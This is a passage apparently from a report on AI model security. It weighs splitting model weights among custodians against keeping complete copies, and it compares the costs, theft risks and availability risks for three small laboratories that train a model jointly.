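| Safety test results | Complete copies with the directors and outside testers | A manager can't bury a result that others already have |
| Work awaiting publication | Complete copies with anyone willing to keep one | The laboratory intends to give it away |

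The working copy is the weakest point because it still has a single custodian. Dividing it among several custodians would protect it better from theft, but the laboratory would do less research, at higher cost, and understand its own model less well. For a model that needs only level 3 protection, those disadvantages outweigh the added security.

Training a model in parts makes more sense for several small laboratories that want a model none of them could afford alone. Suppose three laboratories each have $1 million and don't trust one another with the whole model. If they train it in parts at 63% efficiency, their $3 million buys as much training as $1.9 million would in one data centre, nearly twice what each could buy alone. If they train complete copies, as Lidin and colleagues did, the same $3 million buys about $2.8 million's worth. The two efficiency figures measure slightly different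 things, so the $0.9 million difference is only a rough estimate of the cost of keeping the model divided.

If each of the three partners held a complete copy of the model, there would be a 14% chance of theft and a 0.1% chance of loss. If each held one of three parts instead, the chance of theft would fall to about 0.01%, but there would be a 27% chance that at least one partner was unavailable when the others needed its part. Before training starts, the partners should agree on who keeps an encrypted spare of each part, and what happens to a part if the partner holding it goes bankrupt or changes its mind.
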